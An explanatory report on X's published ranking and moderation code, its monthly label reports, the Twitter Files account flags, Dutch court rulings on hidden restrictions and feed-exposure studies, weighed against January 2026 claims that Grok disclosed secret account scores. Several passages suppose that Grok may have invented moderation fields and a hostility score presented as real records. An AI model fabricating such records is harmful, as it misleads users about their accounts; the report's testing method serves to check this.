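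According to the audit, X made a large update to the 2023 code in 2025, adding 65,319 lines at once and bringing Grok into moderation, annotation and ranking. Social Media Today incorrectly wrote in August 2026 that X had never updated the code.

The three releases of 2026 belong to a separate collection, published under xAI's name and written mostly in different programming languages, so findings about the older code don't automatically apply to the newer code, or vice versa. The May release included Grox and a small ranking model that anyone could run. In August, X added much of the code for filtering and labels, as well as the weights. Until then, outsiders couldn't tell how much any reaction mattered.

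In the May guide, X says it has removed every "hand-engineered feature", meaning a measurement that programmers choose for the model rather than a pattern it learns itself. The guide doesn't mention Tweepcred, but the August code still has a check for accounts with a high page rank, which suggests that account reputation hadn't disappeared from X's systems.

### How likely blocks and reports pull a post down

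The example ranking formula at the start used an invented weight of −10 for a block. The real weights, which X published in August, are much larger for some reactions. *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), a web agency's guide, lists them. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a separate reading of the code done with AI help, gives the same figures for likes, replies and reports.

Suppose the software is choosing between a photograph of a train and an insulting joke for the same reader. The weights below are X's, and the probabilities are invented:

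| Reaction | Weight | Photograph: probability | Photograph: points | Joke: probability | Joke: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 10% | 0.050 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 3% | 0.150 |
| Repost | 1 | 1% | 0.010 | 1% | 0.010 |
| Block | −31.2 | 0.01% | −0.003 | 0.2% | −0.062 |
| Report | −234 | 0.001% | −0.002 | 0.05% | −0.117 |
| Total | | | 0.105 | | 0.031 |

Without the last two reactions, the joke would score almost twice as high as the photograph, because it is likely to provoke replies. The small chance of a block or report puts it below the photograph. If the chance of a report rose from 0.05% to 0.07%, the joke's score would fall below zero.

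A comment in the code explains that the formula uses the probability that a particular reader will report the post, not the number of reports it has already received. Many people were therefore wrong to conclude from the weights that one report cancels 468 likes (234 ÷ 0.5 = 468). Reports are so rare that they need a large weight to make any difference. A coordinated reporting campaign could still affect a post in other ways, such as by changing what the model learns or by triggering moderation.

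The software then adjusts the totals. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, it compresses negative scores into a narrow band just above zero, so those posts rank below all the others but keep their order among themselves. It multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the reader doesn't follow by 0.75, along with those of replies and reposts from accounts the reader does follow. If one author has several candidate posts, the first keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third keeps 43.75%, and later posts keep at least 25%. Someone who posts eight times in a morning may therefore see most of those posts rank low and suspect a shadowban.

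None of these steps uses a stored score for how offensive an account is, but the ranking model can learn something similar. It receives author identifiers and links each one to a list of numbers adjusted during training. If readers keep blocking an author, the model can learn to predict more blocks for that author's next post. This works somewhat like a bad reputation, but the prediction differs from reader to reader, and there is no single number for Grok to report.

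### From a Grox verdict to a hidden post

The ranking model relies mainly on readers' past behaviour, while Grox evaluates the content of posts. According to dicemanorama, a website that explains the May release, Grox uses models that process text and images to check each new post for spam and safety violations and assign it a topic before the post becomes available for ranking.

Grox's verdict on a post can lead other software to store a label under the post's ID number, but Grox does not hide posts directly. When the post is about to appear in someone's feed, the visibility filter looks up its labels and works through a list of rules. The filter can allow the post, cover it with a warning that the reader can tap through, or remove it. It stops checking at the first rule that requires removal.

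*A Like Is Worth 0.5* found that the filter applies 26 more checks to posts by accounts the reader doesn't follow. One reason is that some of X's spam detectors are designed to catch as much spam as possible, which causes more false alarms. Wrongly hiding a stranger's post does less harm than wrongly hiding one from an account the reader follows. The SPAM_HIGH_RECALL label in Roboin Blog's file worked this way. Because of the extra checks, an author's followers may see a post normally while hardly anyone else does.

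Bax's blog, onyxdigital, lists fields in the August code that limit a label to certain countries or viewers, give it an expiry date or tie it to an experiment. A label may also include a score, so a number in X's moderation data is plausible. But this score belongs to a label on a single post, and Bax doesn't describe its scale.

### One path in detail: replies that look like spam

Bax traced how X deals with suspicious replies in the August code. On busy threads, the process works like this:

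1. The software checks how many followers two accounts have, the author of the original post and the author of the post that the reply answers. It continues if either has more than 15,000.
2. A Grok model rates the reply from 0 to 3.
3. If the rating is 0, the software checks whether the replying account has a high page rank or a grey badge. The badge identifies governments, their officials and multilateral organisations.
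4. An account with neither gets a label on its reply, named RiskyHighVizReply. For an account with either one, the software skips the label.
5. The software saves the zero as the reply's ranking score in both cases.

If a government ministry replies to a celebrity and the model rates the reply 0, it gets the same ranking score as a spammer's would, but only the spammer's gets a label. Under the Hood, X's label page, might therefore show the ministry nothing. Bax hadn't seen a file from that page when he wrote this, and couldn't establish that the page uses the part of the code he read.

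The exemption probably has an innocent purpose, such as preventing a mistaken spam label on a government's account during an emergency. If so, it is odd that the software still saves the zero. X may have overlooked the ranking score, or it may have wanted to protect these accounts from the label's other effects without giving bad replies a better position. Bax asked X why it had done this and how often the exemption applied, but his article includes no answer.

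The code has a different procedure for coordinated spam, in which several posts in a thread appear to work together. It ignores threads started by accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers, as well as replies from Grok. It also normally skips replying accounts with a high page rank or a grey badge before running a language model, though such an account could still be flagged for a post further up the thread. The model flags suspicious posts, and ordinary code then discards the result if the model flagged only one post, if the newest reply wasn't among those flagged, or if the thread's author had already answered the person who wrote that reply. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* praises this arrangement because the language model doesn't make the final decision.

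In *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, Aras also found reply scores and judgments about posts in the public code. The exemptions, the follower thresholds and how the zero remains when a label is skipped come only from Bax's reading of the code. He names the files and the exact version he used, so his findings are easy to check. He also marks his weaker inferences. The most important one for account scores is that the page-rank check descends from Tweepcred. He infers this from their similar names and roles, but found no document that confirms it.

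If Bax is right, X was still using an account reputation score in August 2026 and gave privileges to accounts with high scores. That score would loosely correspond to hidden_reputation_score, a field name from the Grok reports. But Bax describes only a yes-or-no check for high page rank, which concerns an account's standing, as Tweepcred did.

Bax found that when X saves a reason for a reply's rating, it keeps the last 500 characters of the model's reasoning. X's records can therefore include written explanations by a Grok model, which slightly weakens the earlier argument that the reports contained so much prose that they seemed out of place as moderation records. However, each saved explanation would discuss one reply and would often begin in the middle of a sentence, while the quoted Grok reports summarise whole accounts and read like finished text.

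### What X withholds

The August release doesn't include the standing instructions that tell Grox's models what counts as spam or a violation. According to a comment in the code, X left them out "to reduce gameability of the system". X did publish the code that assembles part of each prompt. That part tells the model to refer to posts by number and never to flag the first post in a thread.

X's reason is plausible. A spammer with the full prompt could run it on a similar model and keep rewriting a message until it passed. In 2010, Williams gave much the same reason for keeping reputation scores secret. According to Bax's notes, no major platform publishes the prompts of its moderation classifiers. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the instructions treat some opinions as worse than others, and a rubric from 0 to 3 means little without definitions of the four ratings.

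An unsigned guide to the code, *What's missing*, lists other omissions, including some rule files, the system that builds each reader's history and several severity cutoffs, which X replaced with 9.99. If the scores are probabilities, which can't exceed 1, no post could reach 9.99, so it must be a placeholder. A cutoff is useful only if there is a number to compare it with, so X's systems probably do give some content a severity score, but its meaning isn't public.

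Outsiders also lack the full ranking model. The version X released in May takes up about 3 GB and has two layers, or successive stages of calculation. According to Bax's notes, X uses a larger model for the live feed but hasn't said how much larger. The released model shows how the calculation works, but outsiders can't use it to determine why a particular post did badly.

*A Code-Level Audit of X* found the same difficulty in the older code. The audit sorted components by how much of them outsiders can inspect. Those that determine which posts are filtered and how posts are ranked fell into the two least open categories. In one category, the public code shows a request to an outside service and the response, but not how the service produces it. In the other, the code shows only a name. The audit counted 13 places where working code depended on something X hadn't published.

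On 15 July 2026, Musk promised to publish all of X's code after a security review and to let outside reviewers check that it matches the live system, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). The August release did not go that far. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, told TechCrunch that people could run some of the systems themselves, according to Slashdot. They can use the code to see what a program would do with certain data, but they can't confirm that X runs the same program.

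### What X says about ranking accounts

X's help page says that many signals determine how it ranks each account. That is in some tension with the top of the same page, where X denies limiting content "based on an individual's views or opinions".

The signals X describes are about behaviour, and the published formula likewise lowers a post's score when a reader seems likely to block the author. But people often block others because of their opinions. Someone with unpopular views may therefore collect blocks and lose reach, which could look to them exactly like a penalty for those views, even if nobody at X objects to the views and no classifier flags them.

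The code can't fully confirm the denial, because outsiders can't tell whether Grox's instructions are politically neutral without seeing the prompts. The denial also leaves X broad discretion. According to the page, X may limit posts it considers "low quality", which is a much vaguer standard than breaking a rule.

X lists lower ranking among replies as one of its measures against single posts, and the reply score can cause this. Its listed measures against whole accounts are suspension, a temporary read-only mode and a demand to confirm ownership. They do not include a gradual reduction in reach based on a score.

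### Whether anything resembles the score in the Grok reports

These are the scores that the releases and their readers describe:

| Score | Applies to | Scale | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweepcred | An account | 0 to 100 | Standing in the network of accounts |
| High page rank | An account | Yes or no | Apparently also standing |
| Ranking score | A post, for one reader | No fixed range | Likely reactions |
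| Reply score | A reply | 0 to 3 | Definitions withheld, but 0 triggers a spam label |
| Severity score | Probably a post | Withheld | Presumably how serious a violation is |

Tweepcred, like the claimed moderation score, is assigned to an account and uses a similar scale. The severity score may measure something similar to the claimed score. Neither is a rating from 1 to 100 of how hostile or offensive an account is.

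Neither "OHI" nor "Online Hostility Index" appears in X's guides to the 2023 and May 2026 code or in Bax's description of the reply-spam files. Bax read only part of the August release, which contains 370,523 lines, so the terms could appear in the rest. But anyone can download the code and search it for "OHI", and after more than three months, a match would probably have attracted attention.

One of VICE's field names, reply_deboost_active, corresponds fairly well to the reply score, which can lower individual replies. Musk used the word "deboost" publicly in November 2022, when he announced limits on hateful posts. A language model could easily have combined it with "reply", so the resemblance doesn't require a leak.

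The significance of the missing hostility score depends on where X would have used it. Bax's notes quote a news report that the systems in which Grok predicts rule violations remain closed, so a model could produce a hostility rating there without the name appearing in public. If the rating affected an account's place in the For You feed, as for_you_push_level implies, some part of the feed's software would have to use it. X released most of that software in August, and neither of the readings that trace the ranking formula mentions such an input. X could still pass the rating through an unpublished service or convert it into a label with an uninformative name.

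The August release has the most information about labels and filtering, but it shows X's systems as they were seven months after the Grok reports, and X could have renamed or removed a score in the meantime.

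## The label reports X has offered since August 2026

X's published code contains rules for limiting posts but no data about particular accounts. Account owners can get some of that data from Under the Hood, the settings page that X began testing on 13 August 2026. It provides a monthly report on the labels X's systems have attached to the owner's account and posts. Anyone who has asked Grok about their own account can compare its answer with X's report.

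### Who can get a report

According to Social Media Today, X first offered the reports to a random group of accounts that were at least a year old and had posted at least ten times in the previous month. Roboin Blog's writer had no access at launch but had it by 31 August. The blog later reported that X opened the reports to every account that met both conditions on 19 September, Japan time.

Begeek's *Le shadowban devient un peu moins mystérieux sur X* (2026), published four days later, still described the page as open only to certain accounts. Both reports can be right, since the conditions exclude new accounts and people who rarely post. According to popculturenews' *X now lets users see which posts were shadowbanned* (2026), the same conditions applied at the start of November, and users didn't need a paid subscription.

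The page covers only the user's own account. In January, people also asked Grok about other people's accounts, including those of celebrities. Readers can use Under the Hood to check the January reports about celebrities only if those celebrities download and share their own files.

### One file, field by field

Users download the report as a JSON file. Roboin Blog published one in full, and these are its main contents:

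| Field | Value | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| period | 1 to 31 July 2026 | The month covered, in UTC |
| generatedAt | 8 August 2026, 23:59:59 | When X compiled the figures |
| postCount | 383 | The account's posts that month |
| label | SPAM_HIGH_RECALL | The only label on any of the posts |
| about | Automated systems detected possible spam | What the label means |
| effect | Hidden from recommendations to non-followers | What the label does |
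| posts | 2 | How many posts had the label |
| percentageOfPosts | 0.52% | 2 ÷ 383 |
| accountLabels | An empty list | Labels on the account as a whole |
| totalAccountLabels | 0 | The number of those labels |

In a note at the top, X links to its help pages and to the code that generates the report. X also warns that it provides the report on a "best-effort basis", so it doesn't promise that the report is complete.

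SPAM_HIGH_RECALL comes from a type of detector that is prone to false alarms. If such a detector wrongly flagged one innocent post in 200, someone who never posted spam would still get about two labels in a month of 383 posts (383 ÷ 200 ≈ 1.9). The blogger's two labels could easily be false alarms, although the article doesn't describe the posts and the file didn't identify them.

X has confirmed that it restricted two of this account's posts. The restriction was very small, since followers could still receive both posts and the other 381 had no label. If the blogger's audience had collapsed in July, the labels would probably not have been the reason, unless one of the two posts would otherwise have spread widely.

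The file is also of little use to someone who has just lost their audience. When the blogger gained access at the end of August, the latest data were a month old. Roboin Blog guessed that X would release each month's figures early the next month, so a user might have to wait several weeks to find out about a label.

### What X added in September and October

In September, X began including in the reports restrictions that it imposes to comply with local laws. *X shares more insight into penalties impacting post reach* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that users can now see whether X withheld any of their posts after a legal demand, and in which country. This helps users distinguish a government's decision from X's own, and Begeek took that to be the purpose of the change.

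X's public API also has a field for the countries where X withholds an account, so a program connected to X could get this type of moderation data without a leak. None of the five field names that VICE listed refers to a country. This is only weak evidence that Grok wasn't reading records from X, because VICE didn't publish a complete report and the accounts it tried may not have been subject to any legal demands.

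On 30 October, X began listing the individual posts that had received a label, a feature it said had been a top request. The posts appear only if fewer than 5% of the account's posts in the period received that label, popculturenews reported.

Under this condition, an account with 383 posts in a month could have as many as 19 with the same label and still see them listed. In a month with 20 posts, a single labelled post makes exactly 5%, which is too many. Someone who posts between 10 and 20 times a month can therefore get a report but can never learn from it which posts X labelled. Accounts with a large share of labelled posts get no list either, although their owners probably have the most reason to want one.

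X may be trying to avoid helping spammers. Roboin Blog had suggested that the company left out the individual posts to reduce abuse. A spammer who could see which 400 of 1,000 messages had received a label could compare them with the other 600 and rewrite the labeled ones. Under the new condition, that spammer would see only the total.

### How people reacted

Roboin Blog, whose author had earlier built a tool for detecting shadowbans, called the reports a major step forward because X had not disclosed such information before. The blogger also complained that the format is awkward for people who don't program, the data aren't current, and the file doesn't identify the posts. The October change partly addressed the last complaint.

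Others were less impressed. Two days after the launch, Begeek's *Les shadowbans de X deviennent plus visibles, sans vraiment devenir plus clairs* (2026) complained that X was mostly offering totals in a raw file that few people would want to open. Social Media Today also thought users would have to do some work to learn anything from the file, but considered it potentially valuable to creators who earn money from their posts.

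Readers on Slashdot mostly discussed the code X released on the same day, and several pointed out that nobody outside the company can confirm that X runs it. Another reader thought the added transparency was worthwhile anyway. The label reports can't be fully checked either, because an account owner sees only the labels X has chosen to report and can't search X's database for others.

One Slashdot reader described what looks like a false positive. X had permanently suspended the reader's 15-year-old account for "inauthentic behavior" and instantly rejected every appeal. The reader denied the charge and said thousands of others had the same complaint. Nobody can check this from a comment, and it concerns a suspension, which is much harsher than a label. If the reader is right, though, X's automated systems can make serious mistakes about an account, and a Grok report that exactly matched X's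 records could repeat those mistakes.

### X's file compared with the Grok reports

Both kinds of report are in JSON and describe limits on reach, but they have little else in common:

| | Grok reports, January 2026 | X's label file |
|---|---|---|
| Type of value | Grades such as "None" or "Extreme", true or false, and descriptive text | Label names, counts and percentages |
| Unit | The account | Posts, with a separate list for labels on the account |
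| Categories | Mostly hate, misinformation and violence | Spam, in the one file described here |
| Stated effect | Broad, such as suppression or throttling | One specific effect for each label |
| Time period | None quoted | One calendar month |
| Score | From 1 to 100, according to users | None |

The for_you_push_level field has the closest counterpart of the five that VICE listed. The SPAM_HIGH_RECALL label keeps a post out of recommendations to people who don't follow its author, and X shows many of those recommendations in the For You feed. But the label applied to two posts, while Grok's field describes the whole account.

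The blogger's file has no labels that correspond to reply_deboost_active or search_visibility, but someone else's might. If X's reports include the label for spam-like replies, it would roughly match reply_deboost_active. X also says that it can keep posts out of search results, so there may be a label that corresponds to search_visibility.

The remaining two fields have no real counterpart in X's file. The file gives the effect of each label separately rather than a grade like current_reach_suppression_severity. The closest figure is the percentage of labelled posts, which measures how often X acted, not how severely. Nothing in the file resembles hidden_reputation_score, and there are no entries for Premium status or advertising eligibility, both of which appeared in the Grok reports.

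If an account has no labels, which may be true of Danny DeVito's, its file would contain little more than a post count and two empty lists.

X's file joins words with capital letters, as in postCount, while the names VICE quoted use underscores. This difference does not help show whether the quoted names were forged, because onyxdigital found names with underscores in X's own code, including applicable_countries. Large companies often use more than one style.

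The label names are a better test. If Grok had been reading the records behind these files, its answers would probably have included some label names, and a name that X first made public in August would have been especially convincing. The passages VICE quoted contain no label names, though Grok might have summarised real records without including any.

### Why the missing score proves little

X designed the file to tell users about labels, so if the company also kept a secret hostility score, it would probably have left the score out. The absence of a score from the file is therefore very weak evidence that none exists.

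The file also omits some numbers that X's code stores. As onyxdigital expected, the blogger's file has no field for ranking scores, so it couldn't show that a reply score of zero had pushed a reply down. It doesn't give a score for SPAM_HIGH_RECALL either, although the code allows a label to have one. Either X left the score out or those two labels never had one.

Reach can also fall without X making any decision about the account. In 2026, Roboin Blog reported a fault in X's search that hid posts at least seven days old if they had no likes. Small accounts would have had many old posts missing from search, and Grok might have marked them as suppressed if its search tool had the same fault. A label report would probably not have shown the fault, because it was in the search system.

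Other cases are harder to classify. Roboin Blog also described a trend of posting images that change when the reader taps and holds them. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, called it a "spam attack" and said that X had reduced the visibility of such posts. The blog's summary doesn't include the method. If X used a label, the people who posted the images should find it in their files, but if X only changed the ranking, they may find nothing.

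The Grok reports are also hard to compare with the blogger's file because they circulated in January 2026 and the file covers July. X could have introduced, renamed or abandoned labels in between, and labels can expire. Even an owner who saved a Grok report in January can't properly check it against a file for July, since any disagreement may be due to a change in the account's status.

### Checking Grok against one's own file

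The label reports do make it possible to test whether Grok can read moderation records now. An account owner could do it this way:

1. Wait until X has released a report for the previous month, but don't open it yet. An owner who already knows the answer could give it away in the wording of a question.
2. Ask Grok which labels X attached to the account that month and which posts received them. Tell it to answer "unknown" if it has no record.
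3. Repeat the question in several new conversations, with memory of earlier chats switched off.
4. Have a friend ask about the account too. X may share some data with Grok about the person asking, whereas the January claim was that Grok would reveal the scores of any account.
5. Download the file and compare the label names, the number of posts with each label and, where X lists them, the posts themselves.

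If 80% of eligible accounts had no labels, a chatbot that told everyone "no labels" would be right 80% of the time without looking anything up. The best accounts for the test therefore have at least one label, but on fewer than 5% of their posts, so that X lists the posts. An account with 100 posts in the month would need between one and four posts with the same label.

Label names are weak evidence by themselves, because many are in X's public code and spam is an obvious guess. A correct count isn't much stronger. If Grok guessed a number from 1 to 5 at random, and the real number was in that range, it would be right one time in five. Three correct months in a row would be stronger evidence, because the chance of guessing them all is 0.2³, or 0.8%. The total number of posts is also limited evidence, because Grok can search for an account's public posts and might be able to count or estimate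 them.

Identifying the posts is a much harder test. If two posts out of 383 have a label, the number of possible pairs is:

383 × 382 ÷ 2 = 73,153

Someone picking two posts at random would therefore find the right pair once in about 73,000 attempts. Grok could do better by choosing posts that look like spam or have unusually few views. If this narrowed the choice to 20 posts, there would be 190 possible pairs, and a lucky guess would still be unlikely. Before 30 October, owners couldn't run this version of the test with X's file alone, because it gave only the totals.

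The blogger's July file is no longer suitable for such a test because Grok could find the article in a web search. Roboin Blog didn't compare the file with a Grok report when it published the figures.

Users could also contaminate the test by following a suggestion from X. Social Media Today reported that Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, said people could give the published code and their account data to any language model to learn what affects their posts' visibility. That may be a sensible way to understand the file, but if someone gives it to Grok and then asks for a moderation report, the answer may combine real labels with an invented severity grade. A screenshot of the answer alone could look like proof that Grok had read X's database, because the account's owner could confirm some of the figures.

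If Grok repeatedly missed labels that were in the owner's file, it would probably have no access to those records. Access to a hostility score would then be surprising, since X presumably would guard such a score more closely than labels it already shows to the owner. The test can't check the score directly, because the file contains no score to compare it with. Even if Grok got every label right, it could still have made up a score of 41 out of 100.

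Neither result would settle what happened in January 2026. If the original reports were genuine, Grok might still fail the test now because X removed its access after they spread. X might also have connected Grok to the label records only after launching Under the Hood, perhaps to help users understand them, so Grok could pass without having had access in January. A pass would still make the January claim more plausible, because it would show that X was willing to let Grok read moderation records.

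## What internal documents, courts and outside measurements show

X decides what goes into its label reports, but there is other evidence about limits on accounts. Staff screens, court cases and studies of people's feeds show that the company has restricted individual accounts without telling their owners, and that it keeps a detailed log on each one. None of it shows that Grok could read the log.

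### The account flags in the Twitter Files

Shortly after buying Twitter in October 2022, Musk gave several journalists and authors internal documents, which they published as the "Twitter Files" between December 2022 and March 2023. On 8 December, one of them, Bari Weiss, posted screenshots of a tool that Twitter's staff used to manage accounts. Each account's page showed tags, including these:

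| Flag | Account in the screenshots | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Trends Blacklist | Jay Bhattacharya, a Stanford professor who opposed Covid lockdowns | Kept his posts from trending |
| Search Blacklist | Dan Bongino, a conservative talk-show host | Kept him out of search results |
| Do Not Amplify | Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist | Apparently limited how widely Twitter recommended his posts |
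| An instruction to consult a senior team before acting | Libs of TikTok, a conservative account | Stopped ordinary moderators from punishing the account on their own |

Hardly anyone disputed that the flags existed, but people disagreed about what they proved. Weiss presented them as evidence against Twitter's 2018 statement that it did not shadowban. Kayvon Beykpour, a former head of product who had made that statement with a colleague, replied that Twitter had never denied reducing the reach of some content, and that Weiss was calling all such reductions shadowbanning.

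The screenshots also don't establish whether Twitter singled out conservatives. Journalists chose which accounts to show, and nobody published a count of the flagged accounts on each side of politics.

The screenshots help explain why the Grok reports seemed plausible in January 2026. Users knew staff had a hidden page for each account, and a line such as "search_visibility: Suppressed" looks like a text version of the Search Blacklist tag. But the screenshots had circulated widely online for three years, so a language model could easily have learned from them what a secret account record should contain. The flags Weiss described were also either on or off, not scores from 1 to 100.

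### A hidden restriction in October 2023

The case of Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal researcher and privacy activist, is much better documented because X had to explain itself to judges. He won two cases in July 2024. Amsterdam's district court decided the first, about access to his data, on 4 July (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024). A subdistrict judge decided the second, about the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), the next day (Court of Amsterdam, 2024, English translation).

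On 11 October 2023, Mekić posted a link to a news article about criticism of an EU plan to scan private chats for child abuse material. The post contained the Dutch word for child pornography. X's automated system flagged it as a possible breach of the rules on child sexual exploitation and restricted his whole account.

X admitted in court that the restriction kept his account from appearing as a suggestion when people began typing its name to mention him, removed his posts from search, and hid them from the timelines of people who didn't follow him. X didn't tell him about the restriction, and he found out two days later when other users said they couldn't find him.

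On 16 October, X reviewed the post, decided that it broke no rule and lifted the restriction, again without telling Mekić. He first learned which post had caused the restriction from a letter dated 12 January 2024. X had also written of safeguards meant to keep its system from catching journalists and researchers, but these evidently failed for Mekić, who was both.

This was a shadowban as most users understand the word. Mekić was paying $9.68 a month for Premium at the time, which supports VICE's conclusion that payment doesn't exempt an account.

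### What the judges decided

In the DSA case, the judge found that X had broken its contract with Mekić and awarded him the $1.87 he had asked for. The sum matches six days of his subscription:

$9.68 × 6 ÷ 31 = $1.87

The judge also found a breach of Article 17 of the act, which requires a platform to give users specific reasons when it restricts their content. X argued that the article covers only limits on particular posts, and that it had limited an entire account. The Amsterdam court rejected this because hiding an account also hides its posts. It also rejected X's argument that it was too large to write to everyone, since the act places extra duties on large platforms. But the judge did not order X to send a new explanation, because Mekić knew the reason by then. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA’s first shadowban­ning case*, described the ruling as the first he knew of on shadowbanning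 and the duty to give reasons.

The data case matters more for the Grok reports, because Mekić asked for some of the same things that users later thought Grok had given them:

| Request | X's position | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Any blacklists he was on | It did not use them | Refused, because nothing showed that he was on one |
| His reputation scores and labels | It did not use them | X must give him access |
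| His entries in Guano, an internal log | The system existed, but the data would reveal trade secrets | X must give him access |

X had kept Mekić out of search, and the Search Blacklist did the same to Bongino. X may therefore have denied using blacklists because it called them something else.

The judge found X's denial about scores and labels unconvincing after Mekić submitted images of accounts with labels. The ruling dealt with scores and labels together, but the evidence it describes concerns only labels, so it doesn't clearly show that X had reputation scores. Tweepcred is better evidence that the company has used such scores, though it doesn't measure hostility.

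### The Guano log and the appeal

Guano is a chronological record of the actions taken on an account. It combines dates and notes from X's moderation systems, spam filters and advertising settings, according to *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG en het beroep op gerechtvaardigde belangen* (Irion, Leerssen and Metikoš, 2025), an expert opinion supporting Mekić's right to the data. Guano also classifies users' profiles, using categories such as political content.

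The district court had set a penalty of €4,000 for each day that X failed to comply. Pinsent Masons' *Dutch court emphasises need for transparency in digital moderation decisions* reports that the court later upheld the penalty payments. X released the Guano notes with large parts blacked out and appealed. It argued that the full notes would show outsiders how its moderation, spam and advertising systems work. Irion and colleagues replied that a log of results for one user reveals very little about the rules that produced them.

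The Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the uncensored notes and went through X's objections one at a time. On 14 April 2026 it ruled mostly for Mekić. According to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026), X had to show him these parts:

- **Content labels**, including those marking material as unsuitable for work. X couldn't explain how showing them to this user would help anyone evade its systems.
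- **Advertising labels**, which only gave a level of reliability and did not reveal how the system worked.
- **Spam labels**, of which there were few, some of them out of date.
- **Security and technical data**, since Mekić already knew much of the former and X had given only general reasons for hiding the latter.

X could withhold the names of its staff. It could also withhold the exact times of automated actions, because spammers might use them to work out how fast its systems respond. Mekić was entitled only to the day of each action.

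The advertising labels come closest to the account rating that users believed in. But ICTRecht doesn't explain what the "level of reliability" applied to. It could be how far advertisers can trust an account, or how confident the software was in its classification. Either way, it belonged to the advertising system, and ICTRecht doesn't link it to the reach of ordinary posts.

MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026) reports that Mekić had received only about 10% of his data before the appeal ruling. The Dutch state secretary for justice confirmed in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak* (van Bruggen, 2026) that the ruling took effect immediately. She added that the ruling applied existing law to one case, and that enforcing it was up to Mekić, not the government.

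The timing counts somewhat against the January claim. When the Grok reports circulated, X was still fighting this appeal and insisting that one man could not see all the notes on his own account. Knowingly letting Grok print similar records about anybody would have undermined X's argument that such records were trade secrets. An accidental leak remains possible, since Grok's engineers may not have known about the Amsterdam case.

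The contents don't match well either. Guano lists dated actions and named labels. The Grok reports, as far as VICE quoted them, had neither.

### Two legal routes to real moderation data

Mekić relied on two separate rights. The second comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

| | Statement of reasons (DSA, Article 17) | Right of access (GDPR, Article 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to act first | The platform, when it imposes a restriction | The user, who doesn't have to say why |
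| What it covers | A restriction for illegal content or a breach of the platform's terms | The personal data a company holds on the user |
| What the user should get | The type of restriction, its duration where relevant, the facts behind it, any use of automation and ways to appeal | A copy of the data with enough context to check it, and an explanation of significant automated decisions |
| Main limit | It doesn't cover every fall in reach | The company can withhold some data to protect trade secrets or other people |

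According to onyxdigital, the DSA's introductory text lists demotion in ranking and shadowbanning as restrictions on visibility. But a platform must give reasons for a restriction only if it acted because it considered the content illegal or against its terms. If a post ranks low because the model predicts that few people will like it, X doesn't have to explain why.

Platforms must also send anonymised copies of their statements to a public database run by the European Commission. Researchers can use it to study the restrictions a platform reports, but not to find out whether X has restricted a particular account.

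The right of access is the better way to look for a hidden score. EU courts define personal data broadly enough to include opinions and assessments about a person, so a hostility score on someone's account should count as personal data. A user in the EU could ask X for reputation scores, labels and Guano entries, using the same terms as the Amsterdam ruling. If X's reply included a score that matched an earlier Grok report, that would be the best evidence yet for the January claim.

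A file without a score would prove less than a file with one, because an incomplete reply could easily leave it out. X's first reply to Mekić, a month after his request, only pointed him to parts of its privacy policy, and he needed two and a half years and two courts to get the order for nearly everything. Irion and colleagues see the right of access and the right to a statement of reasons as complementary, because a user who never receives a statement can use the right of access to find out whether X owed them one.

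These rights depend heavily on where people live. South African law restricts fully automated decisions only if they have legal consequences or affect a person substantially, and according to Onyxdigital, a label on a reply would almost certainly not meet that test. Even in Europe, the right of access covers only a person's own data.

### What the regulators examined

On 5 December 2025, a month before the Grok reports, the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. Bitdefender lists three breaches: the deceptive design of the blue checkmark, an inadequate public archive of advertisements, and the failure to give researchers access to public data. None concerned shadowbans or account scores. X has appealed to the EU's General Court. In a statement carried by ADF International, a legal group critical of the act, X called the Commission's investigation "incomplete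 and superficial".

A separate Commission investigation, opened in December 2023, is more relevant. On 26 January 2026 the Commission extended it to how X manages the risks of its recommender system, the software that chooses and ranks posts. An investigation is not a finding that X did anything wrong. The Commission can demand internal documents, so it could eventually learn whether account ratings affect the feed, even if X leaves them out of its public code.

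In February 2026, the Berlin Court of Appeal ordered X to give researchers reach and engagement data for posts about Hungary's April election (Reuters, *German court orders X to grant data access for Hungary election research*, 2026). Such data can show that certain posts reached few people, but they don't include the labels or decisions that might explain why.

### Which accounts the feed favoured

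*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an account's exposure depends on ranking. It used data that another team had collected from 806 American Twitter users in February 2023, five months before the company became X. For each user, that team recorded the For You feed and, at the same time, the feed they would have seen with posts in chronological order.

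About three quarters of the participants leaned left. To correct for this, Efstratiou and colleagues matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones, then counted how many of these 376 people had each account in their feeds:

| Account | Feed in order of time | For You feed |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 94 people | 179 people |
| Hodgetwins (conservative commentators) | 11 | 50 |
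| The New York Times | 56 | 23 |
| Associated Press | 52 | 12 |
| The Onion (satire) | 46 | 3 |

The Associated Press lost 77% of its audience in this sample and The Onion lost 93%. The way the feed was sorted can explain these losses without any suppression by Twitter. News organisations post very often, which helps them much less in a feed sorted by predicted interest than in one sorted by time. The study had no access to labels, however, so it can't rule out a penalty.

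Right-leaning accounts gained more than left-leaning ones, whether the reader was a Democrat, a Republican or an independent. To find out why, Efstratiou and colleagues used a regression on 2,667 accounts to estimate how each characteristic related to exposure, holding the others constant. Accounts that posted more agitating material gained exposure, as did accounts that Musk had replied to or reposted. His replies or reposts were associated with exposure to about 1.5 more people out of 376, or four per thousand. Accounts that posted more political material or links lost exposure, as did those with official business or government verification. Paying for Twitter Blue, later renamed Premium, made no measurable difference.

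Once the regression controlled for these factors, leaning right had no measurable effect, though leaning left was still associated with a loss. Musk had interacted with 99 right-leaning accounts, about twice the 48 expected if politics had made no difference. Much of the apparent advantage for the right may therefore have come from what those accounts posted and Musk's interest in them.

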